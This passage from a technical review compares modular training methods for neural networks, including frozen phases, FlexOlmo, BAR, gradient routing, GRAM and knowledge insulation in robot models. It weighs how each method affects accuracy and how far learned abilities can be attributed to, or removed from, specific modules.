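Here p is the frozen generator's prediction, p₁ and p₂ are its predictions with each adapter active, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and q is the combined prediction before rescaling. Combining predictions this way works best if the requests are unrelated. In these graphs the motifs determine the property, and requesting a motif shifted the property by about 20 per cent of its range. The generator trained on both requests could learn this dependence. Tuning w₁ and w₂ did not close the gap, since the best of 16 pairs met both requests 32 per cent of the time.

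Teufel and colleagues raised the adapters' result from 28 to 54 per cent by steering, which keeps 16 candidates in progress and repeatedly copies the promising ones and discards the others. The gain does not show that separate training is better, because they did not steer the jointly trained generator. Steering the frozen generator without adapters already gave 41 per cent. They also used the same model to guide the steering and to check for the motif, so part of the gain may reflect that model's errors.

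For SpikeWorld, joint training reduced the error in predicted results by 17.1 per cent compared with the frozen core. Some of that gain may come from longer training, because the frozen version was not given another 200 updates. Joint training had 3.3 per cent more error than a third version, which updated the core on the action loss alone. That small increase comes from making the core serve several tasks, not from freezing it. Joint training also raised accuracy at matching images with words from 10.0 to 11.8 per cent, while action-only training lowered it to 8.5 per cent. All five runs used the same pretrained core, so they provide little evidence of how much the results would vary with a different one.

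Yu and colleagues also tested a way to recover accuracy without unfreezing anything. After training, they changed how the robot's motors responded to commands and let a small set of corrections outside the model learn from its errors. The corrections used 28.8 kilobytes of adjustable memory and reduced prediction error by 19.3 per cent, compared with 1.93 megabytes and 21.9 per cent for updating the model's own prediction path. This approach therefore loses little accuracy, and the attribution stays clear because the corrections contain everything learned after the change.

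### FlexOlmo: experts trained beside a frozen model

Language models provide larger tests, because developers often want to add a skill without retraining the whole model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a mixture-of-experts model designed for organisations that cannot share their data, such as hospitals and banks. Its experts share the attention part of each layer, but each has its own feed-forward part, which processes tokens one at a time.

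1. Train a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text.
2. Give each data owner a version with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model's feed-forward part.
3. Freeze one expert and the attention part, and train the other expert on the owner's data for 50 billion tokens.
4. Put the public expert and all the newly trained ones into a single model.

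The new experts never train together, but each learns to work beside the same frozen partner. The router needs similar treatment. It gives expert i a score of rᵢ·x for a token with internal values x, where rᵢ is a list of numbers that the owner trains along with the expert. During that training, expert i competes only with the public expert. In the combined model it also competes with experts it has never met, so Shi and colleagues add a negative number bᵢ to its score. Expert i then has to beat the public expert by a margin:

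rᵢ·x + bᵢ > r_public·x

Afterwards, the developers can also tune the router on public documents that resemble the private data. A test with four experts (public text, mathematics, code and educational text) gave these averages over 24 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Mathematics expert's model alone | 42.5 |
| Experts combined without training beside the frozen partner | 38.8 |
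| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, equal compute and half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute and all the data | 51.5 |

At equal compute, FlexOlmo's separate training scored 1.5 points higher than joint training, a small difference for a test with only 100 questions per subtask. With equal data, it scored 3.7 points lower. Which comparison is more relevant to a developer depends on whether they are short of compute or data.

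Averaging also obscures a loss on code. On its own, the code expert's model scored 22.4 on programming tasks, but the combined model scored 17.3, compared with 22.2 for joint training at equal compute. The mathematics score barely changed, from 50.4 before combination to 50.7 after.

In this design, the freeze helps the combination work. Experts trained without the frozen partner diverge, and the combined model is then barely better than the public one. This is another form of the co-adaptation problem, because each expert adapts to the modules it trains with, so all the experts need to train with the same ones.

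The freeze also supports an unusually strong claim about where the model stores what it learns. In a version with seven private data sets, everything learned directly from the news set is in the news expert and its router numbers. Removing them lowered the quality of generated news and had little effect on other tasks. The optional router tuning weakens the claim slightly, because it adjusts every expert's router numbers using public documents selected by a classifier trained on the private data. Removing the news expert after this tuning could leave a faint trace of the news set.

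In a larger test, Shi and colleagues started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2, an open language model, and added experts for mathematics and code. The resulting model scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for the released OLMo 2, which was trained further from the same checkpoint with the same amount of compute. But the model with experts has more parameters and needs 2.5 times as much compute each time it runs, so we can't attribute its 3-point advantage to separate training alone.

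### BAR: unfreezing in stages

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tried the same recipe in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished assistant with 7 billion parameters, but the recipe failed when every shared layer was frozen.

With its embeddings and output layer frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on a test of calling software functions, hardly more than the 19.6 of a model with no tool training. It scored 46.4 once those two layers could also train, while its score on general tasks barely changed, from 38.9 to 39.3. The frozen version did poorly because function calls use special tokens that were new to the model, and the frozen embeddings contained no useful representation of them. Nearly all the accuracy lost to this freeze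 came from those two layers, and the attention layers stayed frozen in both cases.

Mathematics had a different problem. When the model practised on problems with checkable answers and learned from its successes, its reward stayed flat until the attention parts could change too. Morrison and colleagues suggest that feed-forward parts are enough for learning facts but not for learning new behaviour. Their method, BAR (short for Branch-Adapt-Route), therefore uses progressive unfreezing, which releases shared layers only at the stage that needs them:

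| Stage | Experts that go through it | Shared layers that train |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training on a large body of text | Mathematics, code | None |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | All four | Embeddings and output layer |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Mathematics, code | All |

The feed-forward part of the original assistant, called the "anchor" expert, stays frozen at every stage. After the first stage, all the new learning is in the domain expert. After the second, some of it may be in how the model represents tokens, and after the third it may be anywhere except the anchor. Unfreezing fewer parameters, such as only the entries for the new tokens, might have made it easier to attribute tool use to specific parts of the model, but the paper does not report testing this.

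To combine the experts, BAR averages the shared layers that have diverged. It then freezes everything except the router, which it trains on 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. The table compares the result with three alternatives. "Full retraining" repeats mid-training and post-training on all the data. BTX trains separate models with no frozen layers and then combines them in a similar way. The overall score also includes tests of knowledge and reasoning.

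| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Full retraining | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| BTX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 |

BAR scores 1.4 points lower overall than full retraining, mostly because it does worse on code and chat. Its better safety score partly offsets those losses. Morrison and colleagues attribute the safety result to the order of training in a single model. Safety has no reinforcement learning stage of its own, so later training on mathematics and code can erode what the model learned about safety earlier, a problem that separate experts avoid.

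BAR's lead over retraining without mid-training is weaker evidence for separate training, because BAR has five 7-billion-parameter experts and the baseline is a single ordinary model of that size. Two of BAR's experts also had mid-training, which the baseline lacked. BAR also needs most of its experts active at once. Its score fell from 48.2 with four active experts to 36.8 with three.

BTX is closer to BAR in size and used the same training stages for each domain. Its greater freedom raised its mathematics score 6 points above BAR's but lowered its code score 18 points below, perhaps because its models had become too different to combine well.

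The anchor was meant to preserve the original assistant's abilities, but BAR scored ten points lower on chat than the original's 48.9. Although the anchor's weights had not changed, the layers around it had, and other experts now contributed to every answer.

The savings in compute are easier to establish. Suppose a developer adds four domains one at a time. BAR trains one expert per domain, four in total, and retrains the small router with each addition. Retraining from scratch each time means training on one domain, then two, then three, then four, for a total of ten domains' worth of training.

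### Using BAR's additions to assign credit

Morrison and colleagues also added the experts to the model one at a time and tested every version. This works as a record of attribution, since each row shows what changed when a new expert arrived:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| + mathematics expert | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 43.4 |
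| + code expert | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 38.5 |
| + tool-use expert | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 40.6 |
| + safety expert | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |

The results suggest that the experts' names are accurate. Each expert brought a large gain in its own subject: 34.3 points for mathematics, 27.9 for code, 25.9 for tool use and 19.1 for safety. Adding later experts hardly affected performance in the earlier subjects.

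In one unexpected entry, safety rose by 18.2 points when the mathematics expert was added, almost as much as when the safety expert was added. The likely reason is that the researchers mixed general instruction examples into every expert's fine-tuning data to preserve general skills. A mathematics expert fine-tuned without these examples scored 43.2 on safety, below the original assistant, while one fine-tuned with them scored 72.7. The record correctly shows which addition brought the gain, but it would be wrong to conclude that mathematics improves safety.

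The order in which experts are added also affects how much credit each one gets. A model with only the anchor and the safety expert scored 94.6 on safety. If that expert had been added first, it would have received credit for about 43 points instead of 19.

Unfreezing and averaging weaken the record further. Suppose all the experts start from the same attention weights W₀, and reinforcement learning changes them by M for mathematics and C for code. The tool-use and safety experts leave attention unchanged. As experts join, the averaged attention weights are:

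- W₀ + M with the mathematics expert
- W₀ + (M + C)/2 after adding code
- W₀ + (M + C)/3 after adding tool use
- W₀ + (M + C)/4 after adding safety

Adding the safety expert therefore also reduces the attention changes made for mathematics and code from a third of their original size to a quarter. It changes the embeddings, output layer and router too. The difference between two rows includes all these effects, so it cannot be attributed to the new expert alone. In FlexOlmo, by contrast, adding an expert does not change the attention parts.

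This dilution seems to have done little harm. The mathematics score fell only from 57.9 to 56.2, although the attention changes made for mathematics had shrunk to a quarter of their original size. Perhaps the attention parts had to be free to change while the model learned mathematics, but most of the change was not needed afterwards. Or perhaps the retrained router compensated.

Replacing an expert gives somewhat cleaner evidence than adding one, because the number of experts stays the same. When Morrison and colleagues replaced a mathematics expert trained only with fine-tuning with one also trained with reinforcement learning, the mathematics score rose by 13.0 points and no other category changed by more than 1.1. A newer code expert raised the code score by 16.5 points and the chat score by 1.9, and changed the other scores by at most 0.5. But the shared layers and router also changed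 in these replacements. A stricter test would keep both fixed and swap only the expert's feed-forward weights.

### When the cost is large, small or negative

Accuracy falls furthest below joint training when the frozen part lacks information that the task needs. The traffic encoder did not pass on enough about temporary changes, and the language model had no useful embeddings for its new tokens. More training of the other modules cannot fix this, so accuracy levels off early. If the designer can find what is missing, the fix may be small, as with unfreezing two layers for tool use.

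Freezing a module reduces accuracy only slightly when the module's intended function is also what the task requires. In Koh and colleagues' networks, sequential training matched joint training on knee x-rays, where the concepts were those radiologists use for grading, but not on birds. The loss also depends on the amount of data. Karkar and colleagues' sequential networks scored 7 points below joint training with 50,000 images but matched it with 5,000, presumably because joint training needs enough data to make use of its extra freedom.

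When frozen phases do better, joint training has usually gone wrong in an identifiable way. Glasmachers's simulated robot failed in about half of its joint runs, and later training stages probably undid some of the retrained language model's safety training. Frozen phases have a real advantage over current joint methods in these cases, but a better joint recipe might remove it, for example by mixing safety examples into the later stages.

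A designer can measure the accuracy lost to freezing by making two copies of the network at the end of a frozen phase, then training one with the freeze and the other without it. Both copies get the same number of updates and equal effort in tuning the learning rate. The difference in their task accuracy is the accuracy lost by keeping the freeze from that point on. Testing the unfrozen module against its own labels then shows how much of its intended function it lost as accuracy rose.

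## Isolating modules while everything trains at once

A frozen phase determines which module learns for thousands of updates at a time. A training script can instead choose which modules learn from each batch of data. All the modules then develop over a single run, but each batch changes only the ones its label allows.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, mask the training signal according to the data it comes from. In PyTorch, this takes one extra line per layer:

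```python
def forward(self, h, masks):
    for layer, m in zip(self.layers, masks):
        out = layer(h)
        h = m * out + (1 - m) * out.detach()
    return h
```

The designer chooses the mask `m` for each example. The two terms always add up to `out`, so the mask doesn't change what the network computes. But backpropagation treats the detached copy as a constant, so the gradient is multiplied by `m`, which leaves it unchanged when `m` is 1 and blocks it when `m` is 0.

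The general rule is a small change to the chain rule. Write R(a) for the masked gradient of the loss with respect to any value a in the network. Starting from R(L) = 1 at the loss,

R(a) = Σ_b α_ab · R(b) · ∂b/∂a

where the sum covers every value b that a feeds into directly, and α_ab is the mask on that connection for the current example. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation.

A module whose output is masked to 0 for a thousand batches in a row is frozen for that long, while a mask that changes with every batch makes each phase one batch long. Unlike an ordinary freeze, the mask also stops gradients from passing through the module to earlier ones. Because the blocked gradient is zero rather than absent, the module can still drift if its optimiser takes a step.

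In the scalar network, phases this short amounted to joint training, because g and f were correcting the same error on the same data. Gradient routing changes the data whenever it changes which module is training, so each module learns only from errors on its own kind of data.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it. They used handwritten digits as inputs and a code of 32 numbers. Digits 0 to 4 trained only the top half of the code and digits 5 to 9 only the bottom half, while a penalty on large values discouraged the network from using more of the code than it needed. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the bottom half alone. It could reproduce 5 to 9, but gave nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. A code learned from only half of the digits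 normally describes the other half quite well too, so such a clean split is not automatic. The earlier layers of the encoder still learned from all ten digits, so the routing divided only the code.

The results were messier in a language model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology terms, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Removing those units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model had also been relying on them for general text. Removal hurt virology more than web text only after the researchers briefly retrained the model on web text to repair it, and a little on two virology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text. The researchers acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the choice of data, units and masks.

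### GRAM and a rival with a frozen core

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared gradient routing directly with a form of frozen-phase training. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), would let a developer switch on a language model's knowledge of virology for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

In GRAM, the feed-forward part of each layer has a large core and a small auxiliary module for each restricted domain. In the main experiments, the domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The layer adds up the outputs of whatever is active:

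output = core(h) + Σᵢ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(h)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label of the text decides which modules are on and which parameters change:

| Batch | Active | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module with probability p_cr | Everything active |
| Text from domain i | The core and module i | Module i always, the core with probability p_as |

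(Here "the core" includes shared parts such as attention and embeddings.)

The probability p_as, called auxiliary spread, controls how much the core learns from restricted domains. The probability p_cr, called core robustness, controls how often the core trains with a module switched on.

The rival method, FT-LoRA, trains a core model on general text, freezes it and then trains an adapter for each domain on a mixture of that domain and general text. The adapters are low-rank: each adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and only the thin matrices train. Roland and colleagues gave each adapter as many parameters as a GRAM module and matched the total compute. They judged both methods against data filtering, which trains a separate model for each set of permitted domains and excludes data from the others. With four domains and five sets, filtering needs five training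 runs.

They scored the models with a compute ratio. Let L(s) be the loss of an ordinary model on some kind of text after s training steps, with all the data included. For a model with loss ℓ,

compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology is 3.2 after 6,000 steps and 3.0 when training ends at 10,000. A model with a loss of 3.2 scores 0.6, because it predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. Roland and colleagues average this ratio over general text (the core score), domains that are switched on (retain) and domains that are switched off (forget). A low forget score means good isolation, but even a model that has never seen virology scores well above zero, since knowing general English helps it predict any text.

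With every text labelled, GRAM and the frozen-core method nearly tied. Both came close to data filtering at 800 million parameters, and they continued to do so in a series of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Two smaller tests give more detail:

| Test | Method | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, 26 million parameters | Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
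| | GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| | Frozen core with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Restricted domains, 200 million parameters, one run | GRAM | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| | Frozen core with adapters | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The frozen core has lower forget and core scores than GRAM in both tests, so its lower forget scores may reflect a weaker model overall rather than better isolation. The gap between core and forget scores is 0.17 for GRAM and 0.15 for the frozen core on stories, and 0.30 and 0.33 on the restricted domains, so neither method has a consistent lead.

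The evidence is thinnest for the largest models, because Roland and colleagues trained only one of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. GRAM's retain score at 5 billion was also too high, because of a workaround carried over from the smaller models. Training for those models added up the gradients from several small batches before each update, a common practice, and this let gradients from general text dilute the modules' updates. The researchers compensated by showing the models the restricted data three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters they prevented the mixing but left the extra data in.

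Their fix runs each module that should not learn on detached copies of its parameters. Gradients can still pass through the module to its inputs, as in a proper freeze, but they don't accumulate on its weights. In the 200-million-parameter test, this raised GRAM's retain score from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its forget score almost unchanged.

A low forget score could also mean that a module acts as a switch for knowledge stored in the core. Roland and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models, with the modules off, on a small sample of the forbidden text. On the stories, GRAM's forget score rose from 0.77 to 0.86, and the score of the model trained on filtered data rose similarly, from 0.78 to 0.87. The score of a model that had learned everything and then been trained to suppress some of it rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The missing knowledge was therefore about as hard to recover from GRAM's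 core as from a model that had never seen it.

### How much the core should share

The sharing probabilities expose a conflict between performance and attribution. Roland and colleagues varied p_as on the stories, with these results at the two extremes:

| p_as | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Text labelled as belonging to a restricted domain never changes the core at p_as = 0 and always does at p_as = 1. At 1, the model predicts everything better, including the subjects that are switched off. The main experiments used 0.5, so half of the virology batches also trained the core. That may be a good compromise for controlling access, but the virology module may not contain everything the model learned from those batches.

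The other probability, p_cr, guards against co-adaptation. At p_cr = 0, the core by itself scored 0.98 on general text but 0.87 with a module switched on, because the modules had never been trained on general text. At p_cr = 1, the core always trained with a module on and learned to depend on one, so its score fell to 0.79 with all modules off. At values between 0.4 and 0.8, it scored about 0.93 with or without a module.

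GRAM did clearly better than the frozen core when several modules were on at once. Its virology score stayed the same whether the other three modules were on or off, but adding all four adapters together made the frozen-core model worse in every category. This is surprising because GRAM, like the frozen-core model, had not trained with all its modules on. The type of module probably doesn't explain the difference. In a test at 100 million parameters, both methods scored about the same with adapters as with GRAM's usual modules, although that test did not cover combinations.

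Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference. The adapters were also trained on general text, so it can't simply be that GRAM's modules learned to have little effect on such text. Perhaps GRAM's core became robust to the modules because it kept training alongside all of them, which a frozen core cannot do.

### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's other advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels. Filtering and the frozen-core method treated unlabelled text as general text, so any virology in it trained the core. GRAM switched on and updated everything for unlabelled text. The researchers then turned off all the modules in models with 400 million parameters:

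| Method | Core | Forget |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Frozen core with adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 |

A core that trains on unlabelled virology text learns surprisingly little virology from it. The proposed explanation is absorption, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2024. The module first learns features from labelled virology text that are useful for virology in general. It then helps predict unlabelled virology text too, which reduces the error on that text and leaves the core with less to learn.

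A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose the correct output is 5 for virology text and 2 for all other text. The core already outputs 2 and can learn to add w for virology text, while the module can learn to add v. Both v and w start at 0, half of the virology texts have labels, and p_as is 0. Labelled texts train only v, while unlabelled ones train v and w equally. v therefore receives twice as much correction as w, and training ends at v = 2 and w = 1. With the module off, the core now outputs 3 for virology text instead of its original 2.

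In the frozen-core method, the unlabelled virology texts train only the core until w = 3. The adapter then has nothing left to learn, so switching it off has no effect.

Some indirect evidence supports absorption. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which activates only one expert per layer at a time. The expert for the restricted stories was off whenever a story had no label, so it could not reduce the error on those stories. As absorption predicts, removing that expert removed the ability only when every story had a label. But Roland and colleagues call absorption a "candidate mechanism" and say they do not know whether it would hold up under direct investigation. Repeating the experiment with GRAM's modules switched off for unlabelled text would be one test. If absorption is the cause, most of the advantage should disappear.

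The result has other limits. Roland and colleagues had to shrink GRAM's core slightly and its modules much more to make it work, and they report scores only with every module off. Half the data, chosen arbitrarily, also lacked labels. A classifier trained on the labelled half could probably have labelled much of the rest, which would have helped filtering and the frozen core. GRAM's advantage would matter more if the missing labels belonged to texts that are hard to recognise.

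### Separation without labels

Some methods try to produce modules without specifying what each should do. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide the units on each side of a weight matrix into clusters and reward the network for keeping its connections inside them. Their measure, clusterability, is

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

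With four equal clusters, random weights give a C of about 0.25, and a C of 1 means no connections between clusters. Training minimises the task loss minus λC, where λ sets the strength of the reward.

This separated the clusters but did not give them clearer functions. In an image classifier, some clusters came to handle particular classes, such as ships or trucks, but so did arbitrary clusters in an ordinary network. In a language model trained on chemistry questions, the clusters in neither version specialised by type of question. The benefit was smaller circuits, which are the connections left after pruning everything a given class does not need. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had 61 per cent more parameters on average. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but a researcher still has to find out what each one does.

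*Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that backup components can hide the damage from an ablation. Kerce trained a six-layer language model to predict the next token from every layer, weighting the earlier layers' losses at up to a tenth of the final layer's. A control model with the same architecture was trained only on the final layer's loss.

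Disabling two attention heads (units that move information between tokens) reduced the supervised model's performance at preserving capital letters by 11.4 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for the control. Changing the strength of those heads also gave about four times as much control over capitalisation. But the capitalisation test had only eight cases, and a chart in the same paper gives the drops as 2.7 and 0.7 per cent. The largest reported ratio, 23 to 1, comes from 50 pronoun puzzles on which the supervised model's average effect was not reliably different from zero. The extra training losses may make ablation more informative, but they train every layer to do the same job, so they do not assign functions in advance.

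### Keeping the action loss out of a robot's language model

Robot builders have a practical reason to isolate modules. They often start with a backbone, a model pretrained on images and text, and add an action expert, a smaller new network that produces precise movements. The action expert starts with random weights, so its gradients can damage what the backbone has learned. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

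The action expert reads the backbone's internal values through a stop-gradient in every attention layer, so its loss never changes the backbone. The backbone learns from its own tasks, which include describing images and predicting the robot's movements as tokens. Driess and colleagues say that blocking the gradient makes sense "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. Freezing the backbone completely gave 0 per cent performance, because its pretraining had not taught it what robot control requires.

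A version without the stop-gradient had trouble following instructions in a test of putting household items in a drawer, but it did well at clearing a table. Training on ordinary images and text could also preserve the model's ability to follow instructions, so the stop-gradient is not the only remedy. An earlier model that trained only on the action expert's loss needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance. The extra token predictions add about 20 per cent to the resources needed for training, but the faster learning more than makes up for this.

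Other robot builders have adopted the method, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists it among current refinements. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, uses it because letting the action loss reach the backbone made its representations less reliable. *FineART* (2026), a model for robots with two arms, includes a derivation showing that the action loss gives the backbone a gradient of exactly zero. This shows which loss shaped each module, but the modules' functions still overlap because the designers deliberately teach the backbone to predict movements.

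### Choosing between phases and a single run

Gradient routing needs less detailed labels than the sequential schedule of Koh and colleagues, because it needs only a topic for each document, not the correct values at an interface. But a topic label can only divide work between topics. Every knee x-ray requires both perception and grading, so no label on the x-rays could send perception to g and grading to f. A chain of modules needs a separate loss for each module, with a freeze or a stop-gradient between them.

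Frozen phases are easier to verify because researchers can compare saved copies of the network from before and after each module trained. In a single run the modules train together, so researchers have to ablate each one to determine what it contributes. A script can still confirm after each update that the masked parameters did not change. Neither approach detects mislabeled documents, so a virology paper labeled as general biology will train the core in both.

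The two approaches took similar resources to train in Roland and colleagues' comparison, but with a frozen core, a developer can add a domain later by training another adapter without changing anything else. GRAM's results cover only modules that were present from the start, so a new module would need either another full run or its own frozen phase. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation survives post-training. The same uncertainty applies to their frozen-core model if post-training updates the core.

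GRAM's modules combined better than the adapters, but other methods have successfully combined modules trained in frozen phases. FlexOlmo and BAR use a trained router, whereas Roland and colleagues added the adapters' outputs together. Training a small router over the finished adapters, with everything else frozen, would show whether the adapters combined less well because of the frozen core or because their outputs were just added.
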